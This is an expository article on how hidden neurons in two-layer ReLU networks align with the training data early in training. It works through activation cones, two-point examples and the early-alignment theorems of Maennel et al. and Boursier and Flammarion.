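# How neurons in two-layer ReLU networks align with the training data, and what has been proved about it

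## The network, its neurons' boundaries and the arrangement made by the data

A two-layer ReLU network, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, takes a list of numbers, passes it through a single layer of units called hidden neurons, and adds up their outputs. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks used in practice have many more layers, but this one is simple enough for proofs and still learns its own features from data.

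Such networks usually have far more adjustable weights than training examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples exactly. The size of the starting weights can affect which of these training finds. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, trained a network of 200 hidden neurons on five points on a line. The trained network usually joined the points with straight segments, but when started from larger weights it gave an irregular curve through the same points. Their explanation was that neurons with very small starting weights first turn towards a few directions that depend only on the training data, before the network begins to fit the data. Most later theoretical papers either make this explanation precise or examine its limits.

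The network computes

f(x) = Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x)

where x is the input, w_j is the weight vector of hidden neuron j, a_j is its output weight, and w_j·x is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A practical network also gives each neuron a bias, a constant b_j that it adds before applying the ReLU. The formula has no separate bias because it doesn't need one. Append to every input an extra coordinate that always equals 1, and the last coordinate of w_j does the work of b_j. An input x on a line becomes the point (x, 1) in the plane, and a neuron with weight vector (u, b) computes max(0, ux + b).

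### One hyperplane per neuron, one hyperplane per data point

The product w·x treats weights and inputs alike, and one can draw it in two ways.

For a fixed neuron, the inputs x with w·x = 0 form a hyperplane in input space (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), which is the neuron's boundary. On one side the neuron is off and contributes nothing, and on the other its output is proportional to the distance from the boundary. Multiplying w by a positive number does not move the boundary. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) note that a neuron's direction sets the half-space where it is on, and its size sets the slope it contributes there.

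Each training point x also defines a hyperplane in weight space, made up of the weight vectors w with w·x = 0. A neuron is on at x if its weight vector lies on one side of this hyperplane and off if it lies on the other. The hyperplanes for all the training points pass through the origin and together form the data arrangement, which divides weight space into cones. Matena and Raffel (2022), in *A Combinatorial Perspective on the Optimization of Shallow ReLU Networks*, draw this arrangement for five training points. Each neuron is a single point in weight space, and training moves that point while the hyperplanes stay fixed.

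Three inputs on a line, at −1, 0 and 1, are enough to show everything. With the extra coordinate they become the points (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the plane. A weight vector (u, b) gives them the values b − u, b and b + u, so the data arrangement consists of the three lines b = u, b = 0 and b = −u. These lines cut the plane of weight vectors into six cells:

| Weight vectors (u, b) | Signs at −1, 0, 1 | What the neuron does |
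|---|---|---|
| b > u and b > −u | + + + | on at all three points |
| u > b > 0 | − + + | switches on between −1 and 0, rising to the right |
| u > −b > 0 | − − + | switches on between 0 and 1, rising to the right |
| b < u and b < −u | − − − | off at all three points |
| −u > −b > 0 | + − − | switches on between −1 and 0, rising to the left |
| −u > b > 0 | + + − | switches on between 0 and 1, rising to the left |

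Each list of signs in the middle column is a neuron's activation pattern, and all the weight vectors that share a pattern form an activation cone, also called a sector, chamber or activation region in the literature. The general counting formula gives six cones for three points in the plane, as Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) note for a similar example in *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*. Two of the eight combinations of signs, + − + and − + −, are missing because a neuron cannot be on at both ends of a line and off in the middle, or the reverse.

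Patterns can also contain zeros. A weight vector with b = 0 and u > 0 has the pattern − 0 +, and it lies on the ray that separates two cells. There are six such rays, and together with the origin they are the lower-dimensional faces of the arrangement. A randomly drawn weight vector lies on one of these faces with probability zero, but training can move neurons onto them and hold them there.

Neurons in the same cone can have different boundaries. Every neuron in the cone − − + is on at the input 1 and off at the other two training inputs, but its boundary may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. On the training set, these neurons differ only in how strongly they respond to the input 1. At a new input of 0.5, some are on and some are off.

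A neuron in the cell − − − is dead, meaning it is off at every training point. It does not affect the fit and receives no gradient to move it. In this example the cell takes up a quarter of all directions, so a quarter of the neurons would be dead from the start if their directions were chosen uniformly at random.

### Training

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired values, or labels, y_1, …, y_n. For regression the usual choice is the square loss, L = (1/2n) Σ_k (f(x_k) − y_k)². Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates that direction from one example or a few at a time. Most of the proofs use gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a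 smooth path and calculus applies. For the square loss, gradient flow moves neuron j according to

dw_j/dt = a_j D_j and da_j/dt = w_j·D_j, where D_j = (1/n) Σ (y_k − f(x_k)) x_k

and the sum runs over the training points at which neuron j is on. With another loss, such as the logistic loss for classification, a different measure of error replaces y_k − f(x_k), and the rest stays the same.

So D_j is a weighted sum of data points, and neuron j influences it only through its activation pattern and its share of the network's output f. At a small initialisation, f is close to zero, so the error at each point is close to the label. All neurons in a given cell then have nearly the same D, regardless of the other neurons, which is why the cones matter so much early in training.

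Neurons cross from one cone to another. In *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023) show that, for a class of two-label data, a neuron with a positive output weight can only switch on at positive points and off at negative ones in the early phase. It therefore changes its pattern at most n times in that phase. This is not guaranteed for general data.

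The formula is undefined when w_j·x_k is zero, because the ReLU has no derivative there. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) handles this in the standard way, by letting such a point enter the sum with any weight between 0 and 1.

### Two meanings of alignment

People often say that neurons "align with the data", which can mean two different things. The three points illustrate both once they have labels. Let the labels at −1, 0 and 1 be 3, −2 and 1, let the network's output still be near zero, and consider neurons with a positive output weight. We omit the common factor 1/n because it affects only the speed.

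A neuron in the cell + + − is on at the first two points, so its weighted sum is 3·(−1, 1) − 2·(0, 1) = (−3, 1). This vector lies in the same cell, so the neuron turns towards it and stays in the cell. Its boundary settles at the input 1/3, where there is no training point. Alignment here means that a weight vector points along a weighted sum of the data points at which the neuron is on.

For a neuron in the cell − + +, the sum is −2·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 1) = (1, −1), which lowers b until the neuron reaches the ray b = 0. Just across that ray, in the cell − − +, the sum is (1, 1), which raises b again, so the neuron is pushed back to the ray from both sides. With finite steps it zigzags across the ray. Maennel and colleagues show that in the limit of small steps it slides along the ray, following the part of the weighted sum parallel to the ray. Its weight vector ends up pointing along (1, 0),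 and its boundary passes through the training point at 0. In this second sense, alignment means that the weight vector lies on a face of the data arrangement, where it is perpendicular to one or more data points.

The two senses are easy to confuse because one neuron can satisfy both. The vector (1, 0) is also a weighted sum of data points, 1·(1, 1) − 2·½·(0, 1), in which the point on the boundary counts at half strength. The senses still differ in the trained network, where the direction of a neuron inside a cell varies continuously with the labels, while the direction of a neuron on a one-dimensional face depends only on the inputs and doesn't change when the labels change slightly.

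*From Complexity to Clarity* (Pilanci, 2023) argues for the second picture against the first. It shows that when the training loss includes a penalty on large weights, the optimal neurons are perpendicular to a subset of the training points, so their boundaries run through those points. This result describes the best possible network rather than the path of gradient descent, so it is compatible with neurons pointing along weighted sums inside a cell early in training.

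### When directions move at all

All of this assumes that training changes the neurons' directions appreciably, but training may not do so. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, describe lazy training, in which the network fits the data while its weights hardly move and behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights.

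The cause is the scale of the starting weights. Suppose a neuron has output weight a = 100 and a single input weight w = 100, so it contributes 10,000 at the input 1, and other neurons cancel most of this. To raise the total by 1, w only needs to go from 100 to 100.01. A neuron with a = w = 0.01 contributes 0.0001, and both its weights must grow about a hundredfold to raise the total by the same amount. While they grow, the neuron has ample time to turn. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on data from a target network with three neurons. When the starting weights were small, the trained neurons aligned with the directions of the target's neurons. When the starting weights were large, the network fitted the training data about equally well, but its weights moved only slightly. In 100 dimensions, its predictions on new data got worse as the starting scale rose.

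The opposite of lazy training is called feature learning, or the rich regime. Kunin and colleagues compare the two by their activation patterns. In their lazy runs, the neurons' boundaries partition input space the same way throughout, and training only reweights the neurons. In their rich runs, the partition changes rapidly while the network's output is still near zero, and the network fits the data afterward.

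Their paper also qualifies the common claim that small initial weights lead to feature learning. Under gradient flow, a_j² and |w_j|² both change at the rate 2a_j w_j·D_j, so the difference a_j² − |w_j|² stays constant. If it starts out strongly negative, the output weight a_j is small compared with the weight vector w_j. The neuron then turns slowly, because its motion is proportional to a_j, while a_j itself adjusts quickly. In their two-dimensional demonstration, networks with equally small initial outputs aligned clearly with the target when the output weights were larger than the weight vectors, and not at all when they were smaller. Many theorems on early alignment therefore assume that the two sizes are equal at the start, or that the output weight is at least as large.

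A network also approaches the lazy regime as it gets wider, unless each neuron's contribution shrinks enough. Dividing the sum of the neurons' outputs by the number of neurons avoids this and leads to the mean-field limit, which describes an infinitely wide network as a probability distribution over neurons.

### What the evidence has to settle

In the feature-learning regime, we first need to know which directions the neurons align with. The data arrangement gives a finite list of candidates, one weighted sum for each cone, but many of these sums point outside their own cone, so a neuron can't settle in those directions. Early in training, the remaining candidates are the critical points of a single function on the sphere of directions, the alignment function G.

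Neurons that approach a common direction v merge in effect into one neuron, because each contributes a multiple of max(0, v·x) and these add up to a single multiple. A network with a thousand neurons in three directions therefore computes what three neurons could. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, call the number of distinct directions the effective width. They report that nearly all earlier proofs that training reduces it rely on restrictive assumptions about the data, such as mutually orthogonal inputs or a set of just three points. Their own proof drops these assumptions but requires a very wide network.

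The hardest question is whether the early directions survive to the end of training. It seems fairly secure that alignment comes first. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026), SGD trains both layers of a network with 1,000 neurons, and the directions line up while the loss has barely moved. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, a survey with a section on early alignment, judge that it is hard in general to predict where training will end once the network's outputs have grown. Directions can change later even with only two neurons. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), a pair that starts from small weights first collapses onto one shared direction and later splits apart again.

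## How directions settle before the fit begins, worked through with two data points

Two training points are enough to show neurons merging, splitting into groups and settling on a face of the data arrangement. The examples below use two-dimensional inputs and no separate bias, so weight vectors and data points lie in the same plane and a direction is an angle.

### The equations while the output is near zero

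Take the square loss L = ½ Σ_k (f(x_k) − y_k)², again without the factor 1/n. Multiplied out, it is

L = ½ Σ_k y_k² − Σ_k y_k f(x_k) + ½ Σ_k f(x_k)²

The first term is constant, and at a small initialisation the last is the square of something tiny. That leaves the middle term. Since f is a sum over neurons, the middle term is one too, and it equals −Σ_j a_j G(w_j), where

G(w) = Σ_k y_k max(0, w·x_k)

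This is the alignment function. It measures how well a neuron's outputs on the training points match the labels, and in this phase each neuron lowers the loss by raising its own a·G(w), whatever the other neurons do. Within one activation cone the same points are always on, so G(w) = w·D(w), where D(w) is the sum of y_k x_k over the points that switch the neuron on. The gradient flow equations keep their form, now with this D:

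dw/dt = aD and da/dt = w·D

Chou and colleagues get the same equations by setting the network's outputs to zero in the gradient formula, so the neurons no longer interact.

Without weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks all weights, gradient flow keeps the difference a² − |w|² constant. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that with weight decay of strength λ, the difference shrinks like exp(−2λt), so the sizes of a and w even out.

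If a neuron's output weight a starts at least as large as its weight vector w, a therefore never changes sign. If |a| > |w| at the start, a² can never fall below the positive constant a² − |w|². If the two are equal, both shrink at most exponentially and never reach zero. If |w| > |a| at the start, a can pass through zero, and the neuron then turns in the opposite direction. This is a second reason, besides the slow turning described earlier, to assume |a| ≥ |w|, as Boursier and Flammarion do. The rest of this section assumes |a| = |w|.

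### How fast a neuron turns

Let r be the length of w, and φ the angle between w and D. For a neuron with a positive output weight, a = r. The part of aD that lies along w changes its length, and the rest turns it:

dr/dt = r|D| cos φ and dφ/dt = −|D| sin φ

The length r does not appear in the second equation, so a neuron a million times smaller turns just as fast, although its length changes a million times more slowly in absolute terms. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) attribute early alignment to this difference in rates.

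The angle equation has an exact solution. The derivative of tan(φ/2) is ½(dφ/dt)/cos²(φ/2), and since sin φ = 2 sin(φ/2) cos(φ/2), this comes to −|D| tan(φ/2). Therefore

tan(φ/2) = tan(φ₀/2)·exp(−|D|t)

where φ₀ is the starting angle. The length grows at most like exp(|D|t), because cos φ is at most 1. Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023), in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, derive the angle law in an equivalent form and also give the exact length:

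r = r₀ [cos²(φ₀/2)·exp(|D|t) + sin²(φ₀/2)·exp(−|D|t)]

Suppose |D| = 1 and a neuron starts with length 0.001, 60° away from D. At t = 3.45, the factor exp(−t) is 0.032, so tan(φ/2) has dropped from 0.577 to 0.018 and the neuron is about 2° from D. Its length is still only about 0.024, so its output at a point of length 1 is at most 0.024², or about 0.0006. If it kept growing at this rate, it would not reach length 1 until about t = 7.2.

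A smaller starting length delays the neuron's growth but not its turning, and the delay grows only with the logarithm of the reduction. If the neuron starts a thousand times shorter, at length 0.000001, it is again 2° away at t = 3.45, and it reaches length 1 at about t = 14, roughly twice as late as before. The number of neurons also matters, because a thousand neurons that each contribute 0.0006 could together produce an output of nearly 0.6, which is not small next to a label of 1. Boursier and Flammarion therefore divide each neuron's starting weights by the square root of the number of neurons.

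A second explanation of why neurons align does not assume |a| = |w|. The velocity dw/dt is always parallel to D, so within a cone the component of w perpendicular to D does not change. If b is the component of w along D, then da/dt = |D|b and db/dt = |D|a, so a + b grows like exp(|D|t) while a − b decays. Maennel and colleagues solve the early phase in this form. The neuron ends up along D because b outgrows the fixed perpendicular component.

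*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* applies the same split to ordinary SGD, for random Gaussian inputs and a linear target. In that setting, the perpendicular part stays near its starting size but isn't exactly constant. The paper also points out that the starting value of a + b determines how large each neuron is when alignment ends, relative to others aligning in the same direction. With |a| = |w|, a neuron that starts 60° from D contributes about 56% as much at the end of the phase as one that started at the same size but already aligned.

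For a neuron with a negative output weight the signs reverse. It turns away from D, and tan(φ/2) grows like exp(|D|t).

### Where the turning stops

These formulas hold while the neuron stays in one cone. When it crosses into another, D jumps because a point enters or leaves the sum. G stays continuous because that point has w·x_k = 0 at the crossing and contributes nothing. In the plane, G on the circle of directions consists of cosine arcs, |D| cos φ on each cone, that meet at kinks. Neurons with positive output weights move up this curve, and those with negative output weights move down it.

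Maennel and colleagues calculate that a climbing neuron raises G at the rate |D|² sin² φ. G is bounded on the circle, so it can't keep rising at that rate unless φ approaches zero, and the neuron can pass through only finitely many cones. So either the neuron goes dead or its direction approaches an extremal vector, which is a critical point of G.

Inside a cone, a critical point is a direction parallel to D, so one exists only if D or −D lies in that cone. Maennel and colleagues' definition includes only strict local maxima and minima, whereas Boursier and Flammarion's includes every critical point where D is nonzero. Critical points can also occur at the kinks, on faces of the data arrangement. For n inputs on a line, with a bias, Xu and colleagues show that there are at most 2n strict maxima and minima inside cones and at most 2n on the boundaries between them.

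In the examples that follow, both data points have length 1, and the neurons have positive output weights and random starting directions. A neuron is on at a data point if the angle between the neuron's direction and the point is less than 90°.

### Points at 0° and 60° with the same label

Let both labels be +1. Neurons with directions between −90° and 90° are active on the first point, and those between −30° and 150° are active on the second. Neurons in the remaining third of the circle are dead.

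When a neuron starts at −60°, only the first point is on, so D is that point, at 0° and with length 1. The neuron turns towards the first point until it reaches −30° at t = 0.77, where the second point switches on. D then becomes the sum of the two points, at 30° and with length √3, or about 1.73. The neuron's angle to D jumps from 30° to 60°, but G doesn't change, since 1·cos 30° and 1.73·cos 60° are both 0.87. The longer D turns the neuron faster, bringing it within about 2° of 30° 2.0 units of time later.

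Neurons that start between 90° and 150° do the same from the other side. Within 1.32 units of time, every live neuron is on at both points, and from then on they all approach 30°, the only maximum of G. Their directions never coincide exactly, but once they are close together, the gap between any two of them halves about every 0.4 units of time.

### Points at 0° and 120° with the same label

Now move the second point to 120° and keep both labels at +1.

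| Starting direction | On at | D points to | Outcome | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −90° to 30° | the point at 0° | 0° | merge at 0° | 1/3 |
| 30° to 90° | both points | 60° | merge at 60° | 1/6 |
| 90° to 210° | the point at 120° | 120° | merge at 120° | 1/3 |
| 210° to 270° | neither | nowhere (D = 0) | dead | 1/6 |

Each live cone contains its own D, so no neuron ever changes its activation pattern. Two neurons that start at 29° and 31° end up 60° apart. D has length 1 in all three live cones, so the three groups grow at the same rate until the fit begins. The effective width after alignment is three, however many neurons the network has.

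### Why the angle between the points matters

When two points have positive labels, a neuron that is on only at the first turns its weight vector toward that point. If the angle between the points is acute, a weight vector aligned with the first point is also on at the second, so the neuron must turn on at the second point before it reaches that alignment. If the angle is obtuse, the neuron aligns with the first point without turning on at the second. Neurons therefore merge when the angle between points with the same label is acute and separate when it is obtuse. The lengths of the points and the sizes of their labels don't affect this outcome.

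The sizes of the labels do affect the middle group. Suppose the point at 0° has label 3 and the point at 120° still has label 1. For a neuron that is on at both points, D now lies at about 19°, outside the cone from 30° to 90°. The neuron crosses 30°, switches off at the 120° point and joins the group at 0°. Half the neurons end up at 0° and a third at 120°, with no group between them. The middle group remains only if the smaller label is more than half the larger one.

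The merging half of the rule extends to any number of points. If all labels are positive and all angles between points are acute, D has a positive dot product with every training point whenever the neuron is on for at least one of them. For a neuron with a positive output weight, every w·x_k then rises, and the neuron switches on for one point after another until it is on for all of them. Chistikov and colleagues make this argument rigorous for labels produced by a single neuron. In the same setting, neurons with negative output weights turn away from the data until they are dead.

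Two points at right angles are the borderline case. A neuron that is active only at the first point turns toward that point, which lies on the hyperplane where the neuron would also become active at the second. By the tangent law, the neuron never reaches that direction during this phase, so its activation pattern doesn't change. With n mutually orthogonal points, the number of extremal vectors grows like 2ⁿ.

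Simulations in the plane with ordinary gradient descent show the same kinds of outcome. In a run of 3,000 steps by Chou and colleagues, the neurons end up pointing in three directions. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* trains 50 neurons on a small data set with two labels. Apart from dead neurons, those with positive output weights line up in one direction and those with negative output weights in another. The loss falls only after that, in two sharp drops.

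### Points at 0° and 60° with opposite labels

Go back to points 60° apart, and change the label of the point at 60° to −1.

A neuron between −90° and −30° is on only at the positive point, so it turns up towards 0°. A neuron between −30° and 90° is on at both points. Its D is the first point minus the second, a vector of length 1 at −60°, so it turns down. Both kinds of neuron reach −30° and stay there, because a neuron that moves slightly to either side turns back. A weight vector at −30° is perpendicular to the point at 60°, so the boundaries of these neurons pass through the negative point.

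The neurons reach the ray in finite time, because the vector D that each one is turning toward lies beyond the ray, so they are still turning at a nonzero speed when they hit it. A neuron that starts at 30° is 90° away from its D, and it hits the ray at t = 1.32, when that angle has shrunk to 30°. The slowest neuron, which starts just below 90°, takes until t = 2.63. Once on the ray, the neurons share exactly the same direction, whereas neurons that merge inside a cone only get closer and closer.

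Half of all neurons end this way, and a third are dead from the start. The remaining sixth, between 90° and 150°, are initially on only at the negative point. With a positive output weight, they turn away from that point until they are dead too.

Similarly, half of the neurons with negative output weights collect at 90°, where their boundaries pass through the positive point. Each group is then active at one data point and outputs zero at the other, so the two groups could fit both labels by growing without changing direction.

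If the negative label is −0.3 instead of −1, D for a neuron that is on at both points lies at −17°, inside the cone, and the neurons merge there without reaching the ray. They settle on the ray only if the negative label is at least half the size of the positive one.

### Motion along a face

The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so at −30° the equation dw/dt = aD depends on the slope we assign there. Common software sets it to 0. D is then the first point alone, which pushes the neuron into the region where both points are on, and there D pushes it back. No continuous path can follow both pushes, so with this convention the equation has no solution once the neuron reaches −30°.

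The remedy mentioned earlier uses a generalised gradient called the Clarke subdifferential, which lets a point on the boundary enter the sum with any weight η between 0 and 1. Let x₁ be the positive point and x₂ the negative one. The path must then satisfy dw/dt = a(x₁ − ηx₂) for some permitted η at almost every moment. To stay on the ray, the neuron needs a velocity perpendicular to x₂, so x₁·x₂ − η = 0 and η = ½. The resulting D, x₁ − ½x₂, points along −30° and has length 0.87, so the neuron keeps its direction and continues to grow.

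This vector is also the part of D parallel to the ray, which Maennel and colleagues use. It is also the shortest vector that the permitted slopes allow, which Boursier and Flammarion use to define G on faces as well. When gradient descent takes finite steps, the neuron zigzags, and η = ½ means that it spends half its steps on each side.

The range of η also explains why neurons sometimes cross a face without stopping. When both labels are +1 and the points are 60° apart, staying at −30° would require η = −½, which is outside the allowed range. In that kind of data, no live neuron with a positive output weight stops on a face, and fixing the slope at 0 causes no problems. Chistikov and colleagues confirm this for their setting and note that fixing the slope at 0 fails in other settings because of zigzagging.

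The path may no longer be unique under the generalised gradient. With equal labels at 0° and 120°, the ray at 30° is a minimum of G, and a neuron with a positive output weight could stay there with η = ½. It could also leave at any moment, towards 0° or 60°, and every one of these paths satisfies the rule. This hardly matters in the plane, because neurons with positive output weights move away from the ray and start exactly on it with probability zero. In higher dimensions, G can have saddle points, which attract neurons from some directions and repel them in others. The theorem that Boursier and Flammarion prove for general data therefore either assumes that there are no saddle points or puts extra conditions on the neurons.

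## What is proved about early alignment for general data

The two-point examples treat the network's output as exactly zero while the neurons turn, but in a real network it is only small. A proof for general data has to show that this small output doesn't turn the neurons toward other directions, and that they finish aligning before the network starts to fit the data. Maennel and colleagues gave the first general argument, for infinitely small starting weights. Boursier and Flammarion later gave a rigorous one with explicit bounds.

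Both arguments use the vector D(w) and the alignment function G(w) = w·D(w) from those examples. For losses other than the square loss, y_k in the formula for D stands for the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, evaluated where that output is zero. For the logistic loss with labels ±1, this equals half the label.

### A finite list of limit functions

Maennel and colleagues multiply all starting weights by a number λ and ask which function the trained network computes as λ goes to zero. For any set J of extremal vectors, they consider a network with one neuron for each vector. Each neuron starts infinitesimally small, points along its extremal vector, and has an output weight of the matching sign. f_J is the function this network computes after gradient flow has trained it to the end. The data arrangement has finitely many cones, so there are finitely many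 functions f_J.

By the paper's Theorem 1, a two-layer ReLU network of any width, started from almost any weights, computes one of the functions f_J in the limit. The width affects which f_J the network reaches but adds no new functions to the list.

Suppose the data are two points, x₁ at 0° with label 3 and x₂ at 120° with label 1. Neurons with positive output weights gather at 0° or at 120°, so the list for them has four entries: neither direction, only 0°, only 120°, or both. A network with a thousand randomly directed neurons almost certainly has some in each group. It then computes 3·max(0, x₁·x) + max(0, x₂·x), which a network of two neurons could also compute.

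The two groups grow at different rates. A neuron aligned with D grows roughly like λ·exp(|D|t), so it reaches size 1 at about t = ln(1/λ)/|D|. In the example, |D| is 3 for the first group and 1 for the second. With λ = 10⁻⁶, the first group reaches size 1 at about t = 4.6 and the second at about t = 13.8. The gap between these times grows without limit as λ shrinks, so the first group finishes its part of the fit while the second is still negligible.

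Their Theorem 2 is based on the idea that one can also obtain every f_J by growing a network one neuron at a time. The procedure starts with no neurons, adds an infinitesimal one at an extremal vector, and trains to convergence. It then computes a new G from the remaining errors, adds a neuron at one of its extremal vectors, and trains all the neurons again. It needs at most |J| additions. The added neurons may lie in different cones from those in J, because the errors change between additions.

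The converse fails, since growing a network can produce functions not on the list. Suppose all inputs lie inside the unit ball before the constant coordinate 1 is appended, and all labels are positive. All angles between the data points are then acute, and the only extremal vector lies in the cone where a neuron is active on every data point, so the list contains nothing more complex than a single neuron, which usually can't fit the labels. But the growing procedure can continue, because the errors left by the first neuron define a new G with new extremal vectors.

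Maennel and colleagues consider the growing procedure closer to practice. With small but finite starting weights, some neurons are still in other cones when the fit begins, and these neurons can serve as the later additions. Maennel and colleagues conjecture that the procedure stops after a number of additions that depends only on the number of points n and the dimension d, and guess that this number is usually between n/d and n.

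### Where the 2018 argument is informal

The early phase is the most careful part of Maennel and colleagues' treatment, but it has a gap. They use the rate at which neurons climb G, |D|² sin² φ, to bound the time until every neuron is close to its D. But sin φ is also small when a neuron points almost directly away from D. With |D| = 1 and |a| = |w|, a neuron that starts 179° from D takes 4.7 units of time to come within 90°, and one that starts at 179.9° takes 7.0. In a finite network this only delays alignment. As the width grows, some neurons start ever closer to 180°, so no single waiting time is long enough for all neurons at every width.

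The authors give only what they call a "physicist's proof" of what happens after the early phase. They need the final function to depend continuously on the network's state when alignment ends. A standard theorem gives this for smooth differential equations, and they assume that it also holds for a flow that changes abruptly at the faces of the data arrangement. In support, they check what happens to nearby paths when a neuron enters, leaves or crosses a face. But this kind of continuity holds over a fixed stretch of time, and Theorem 1 is about the end of training, after waits that grow without bound as λ shrinks.

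Boursier and Flammarion object mainly that the argument is heuristic and applies only to infinitely small weights. It doesn't establish how small λ has to be or how closely the neurons have aligned at a given time. Their own theorem establishes both, but only for the early phase.

### The theorem of Boursier and Flammarion

They consider a network of m neurons with starting weights

a_j = (λ/√m) ã_j and w_j = (λ/√m) w̃_j

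where |ã_j| is at least |w̃_j| and the average of ã_j² is at most 1. The data come from a distribution with a density, and G has no saddle points. The loss may be the square loss or the logistic loss. The theorem also covers leaky ReLU, a variant that multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

In this setting D includes the factor 1/n, and D_max is its greatest length over all weight vectors. Choose a number ε between 0 and 1/3. The theorem describes the network at the time

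τ = ε ln(1/λ)/D_max

provided that λ is below a threshold λ*. It has two parts:

1. Up to time τ, every output weight stays between λ^(2ε) and λ^(−2ε) times its starting size. Since it starts with a factor λ, it is still small at τ.
2. At time τ, every neuron that meets a condition on its starting position is either dead or aligned with an extremal vector. Neurons with positive output weights are at local maxima of G, and those with negative output weights are at local minima.

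To measure alignment they use u = w/a, the weight vector divided by the output weight. Its length is at most 1, because |a| starts at least as large as |w| and remains so. For an aligned neuron,

|D| − C·λ^(ε|D|/D_max) ≤ u·D ≤ |D|

where C depends on the data and on the condition on the neuron. The product u·D can be close to |D| only if u points along D and has length close to 1. So the bound also shows that |w| and |a| have become nearly equal.

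The only other possibility is that u points exactly opposite to D, as in the earlier example with equal positive labels at 0° and 120°. There, G has a local minimum with a positive value on the ray at 30°, and a sixth of the neurons with negative output weights turn to this ray and stop. Their boundaries then pass through the second data point, but the neurons shrink instead of growing.

For example, if λ = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.3 and D_max = 1, then τ is about 4.1. Ignoring constants, the network's outputs are at most about λ^0.8, or 0.000016, and the alignment error is about λ^0.3, or 0.016, for neurons whose D has the maximum length. Neurons with a short D are much less aligned at time τ. If D is one third as long, the error is about λ^0.1, or 0.25.

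The constant C can be very large because it contains the factor exp(4D_max²/(D_min² α²)), where D_min is the smallest nonzero length of D and α is a margin of at most 1. If D_max is twice D_min and α is ½, this factor is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. For such data, the bound is informative only when λ is far smaller than anyone would choose in practice. In simulations, neurons align at much larger values of λ, including λ = 0.001 in Boursier and Flammarion's own run. The theorem is therefore better read as a result about how the error scales than as a guarantee for a particular network.

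### What the assumptions exclude

As before, the requirement |a| ≥ |w| fixes the sign of each output weight.

The assumption that the data have a density ensures that, with probability one, no cone's D lies exactly on the edge of that cone. If it did, an arbitrarily small network output could move D to either side of the edge and change where the neurons settle. The assumption therefore excludes exactly orthogonal inputs, the borderline case between merging and separating. Read literally, it also excludes labels of ±1 and the constant coordinate that stands in for a bias. However, Boursier and Flammarion point out that the theorem holds for any fixed data set that satisfies the few lemmas they derive from the assumption.

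The condition on individual neurons has two parts. First, at the start, u·D must be greater than −√(1 − α₀²)·|D| for a chosen α₀ > 0. This excludes the slow neurons that start almost opposite to D, which the 2018 time bound did not account for. A smaller α₀ covers more neurons but requires a smaller λ. For any fixed α₀, a small fraction of the neurons in an infinitely wide network fail the condition.

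Starting with larger output weights removes this difficulty. If |a| is at least 2|w|, then u has length at most ½, and every neuron meets the first part for any α₀ below 0.87. If a neuron starts opposite to D, its large output weight then pushes w along D, past the origin and out on the other side, so the neuron doesn't have to turn slowly through 180°. If |D| = 1 and the neuron stays in one cone, w has a positive component along D within 0.55 units of time. Boursier and Flammarion use this starting rule in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* to make all the neurons align.

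The second part of the condition requires a weight vector that reaches zero to stay there. When |a| > |w|, w can shrink to exactly zero while a does not. The zero vector borders every cone, so the generalised gradient may allow w to leave zero at any time and in several directions. Common software keeps w at zero. If |a| = |w| at the start, w never reaches zero, so this part holds automatically.

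The threshold λ* depends on the smallest nonzero length of D, the distance from the extremal vectors to the edges of their cones, and, for cones with no extremal vector, how far D stays outside the cone. More data points cut weight space into narrower cones, which tends to reduce these quantities. Boursier and Flammarion do not determine how λ* depends on n and d in general. For one linear data model, the later paper gives a threshold of order 1/d, assuming that no input is nearly perpendicular to the target direction.

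### How the proof works

The first step is to show that the neurons stay small. An output weight grows at a rate of at most |w||D|, which is at most |a| times D_max plus a correction for the network's output. By time τ it has therefore grown by a factor of about exp(D_max τ) = λ^(−ε), and the bound λ^(−2ε) leaves room for the correction. The output at an input x is at most

|x| Σ_j |a_j||w_j| ≤ |x| Σ_j a_j² ≤ |x| λ^(2−4ε)

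The growth bound assumes a small output. To avoid circular reasoning, Boursier and Flammarion consider the first time Σ_j a_j² reaches λ^(2−4ε) and show that it can't come before τ. The argument relies on the factor 1/√m in the starting weights, which keeps the initial sum below λ² however many neurons there are.

The next step is to replace the network's outputs with zero, which changes D by an amount of order λ^(2−4ε). When λ is below the threshold, this change is too small to move an extremal vector out of its cone or off its face.

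They then follow u. From dw/dt = aD and da/dt = w·D one gets

du/dt = D − (u·D)u and therefore d(u·D)/dt = |D|² − (u·D)²

up to the same small error. The right-hand side can't be negative, since u has length at most 1. And because u·D equals G(w)/a, neurons with positive output weights climb G and those with negative output weights descend it, with their speed measured on the scale of u.

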